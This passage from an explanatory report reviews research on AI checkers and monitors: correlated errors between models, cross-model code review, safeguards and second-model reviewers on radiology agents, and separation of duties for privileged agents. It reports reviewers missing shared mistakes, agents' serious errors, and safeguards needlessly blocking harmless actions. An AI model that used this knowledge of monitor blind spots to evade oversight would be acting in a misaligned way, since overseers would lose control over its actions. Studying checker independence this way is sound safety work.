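Gorbett and colleagues found those two correlations for pairs of models from the same family and from different families. They tested 15 models, and for this comparison they read each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairs from different families accepted 8.9 percent of the same false claims, compared with 9.8 percent for pairs from the same family. A second way of reading the verdicts reversed the order, with 8.9 percent for different families and 8.4 percent for the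 same family. Independence is still valuable, but buying the checker from another company seems to add only a little of it.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a strong model from another company found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original. The study is small, and Song excluded one set of reviews because its origin was uncertain.

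Gorbett and colleagues also found a simple way to catch some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. They asked each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both do this must share an error. A landlord could test two models that approve entry requests by asking each about "this request justifies entry now" and "this request does not justify entry now". The test misses cases in which both models are consistently wrong, for example because both accepted the same false message.

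### Checking an action before it takes effect

Most of this research measures judgements about text. A radiology experiment comes closer to approving physical entry, because the checker could stop an action before it happened. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had six AI agents write records for invented patients, such as a summary of who had been told about a scan. In nearly half the cases, one document contained a misleading statement. For example, a letter named the wrong side of the body. None of these statements was an instruction to the agent, so this was not prompt injection.

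With only ordinary permissions, the agents made at least one serious error in 19.4 percent of attempts. Fixed rules, such as rejecting a report from another examination, reduced this to 16.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a second model to review each action after the rules reduced it to 13.2 percent, about a third below the rate with permissions alone. A stronger reviewing model from another company, tested on two of the agents, did not reduce serious errors further.

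One likely reason is that the checker read the same records as the agent. When a case included a misleading document, the agents opened it 83 percent of the time, whether or not they made a mistake. Agents that made mistakes had usually seen the information and misjudged it, and a checker reading the same records can misjudge it too. So can an approver of door requests who reads only the tenant's message.

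About two-thirds of the actions that the safeguards blocked would have been harmless. These needless refusals did little harm in the experiment, because the agent received the reason for each refusal and could try again. Eminovic and colleagues detected no fall in the number of tasks completed. A needless refusal would do more harm if it kept a plumber outside a locked apartment with water running inside.

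Separating duties in software can have a much larger effect when the limits are outside the model. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Qishuai Jing (2026) separated planning, approval, execution and auditing, and added a sandbox. Together, these changes cut successful harmful actions from 98.3 to 7.7 percent but also blocked 11.1 percent of legitimate tasks.

Buyers usually can't tell how independent a supplier's checker is. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public descriptions of agent systems. Many mentioned reviewers, judges or guardrails, but only four clearly showed that the checker was independent of the agent. A human reviewer may not be independent either if they see only the agent's summary. The paper recommends that suppliers publish who does the checking, what evidence they get, how it differs from the agent's evidence and what happens if the check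 fails. Genetec promises that users must approve sensitive actions, which identifies the checker and implies that an action won't go ahead without approval. A landlord would still have to ask what the user sees before approving, and whether any of it comes from a source other than the agent.
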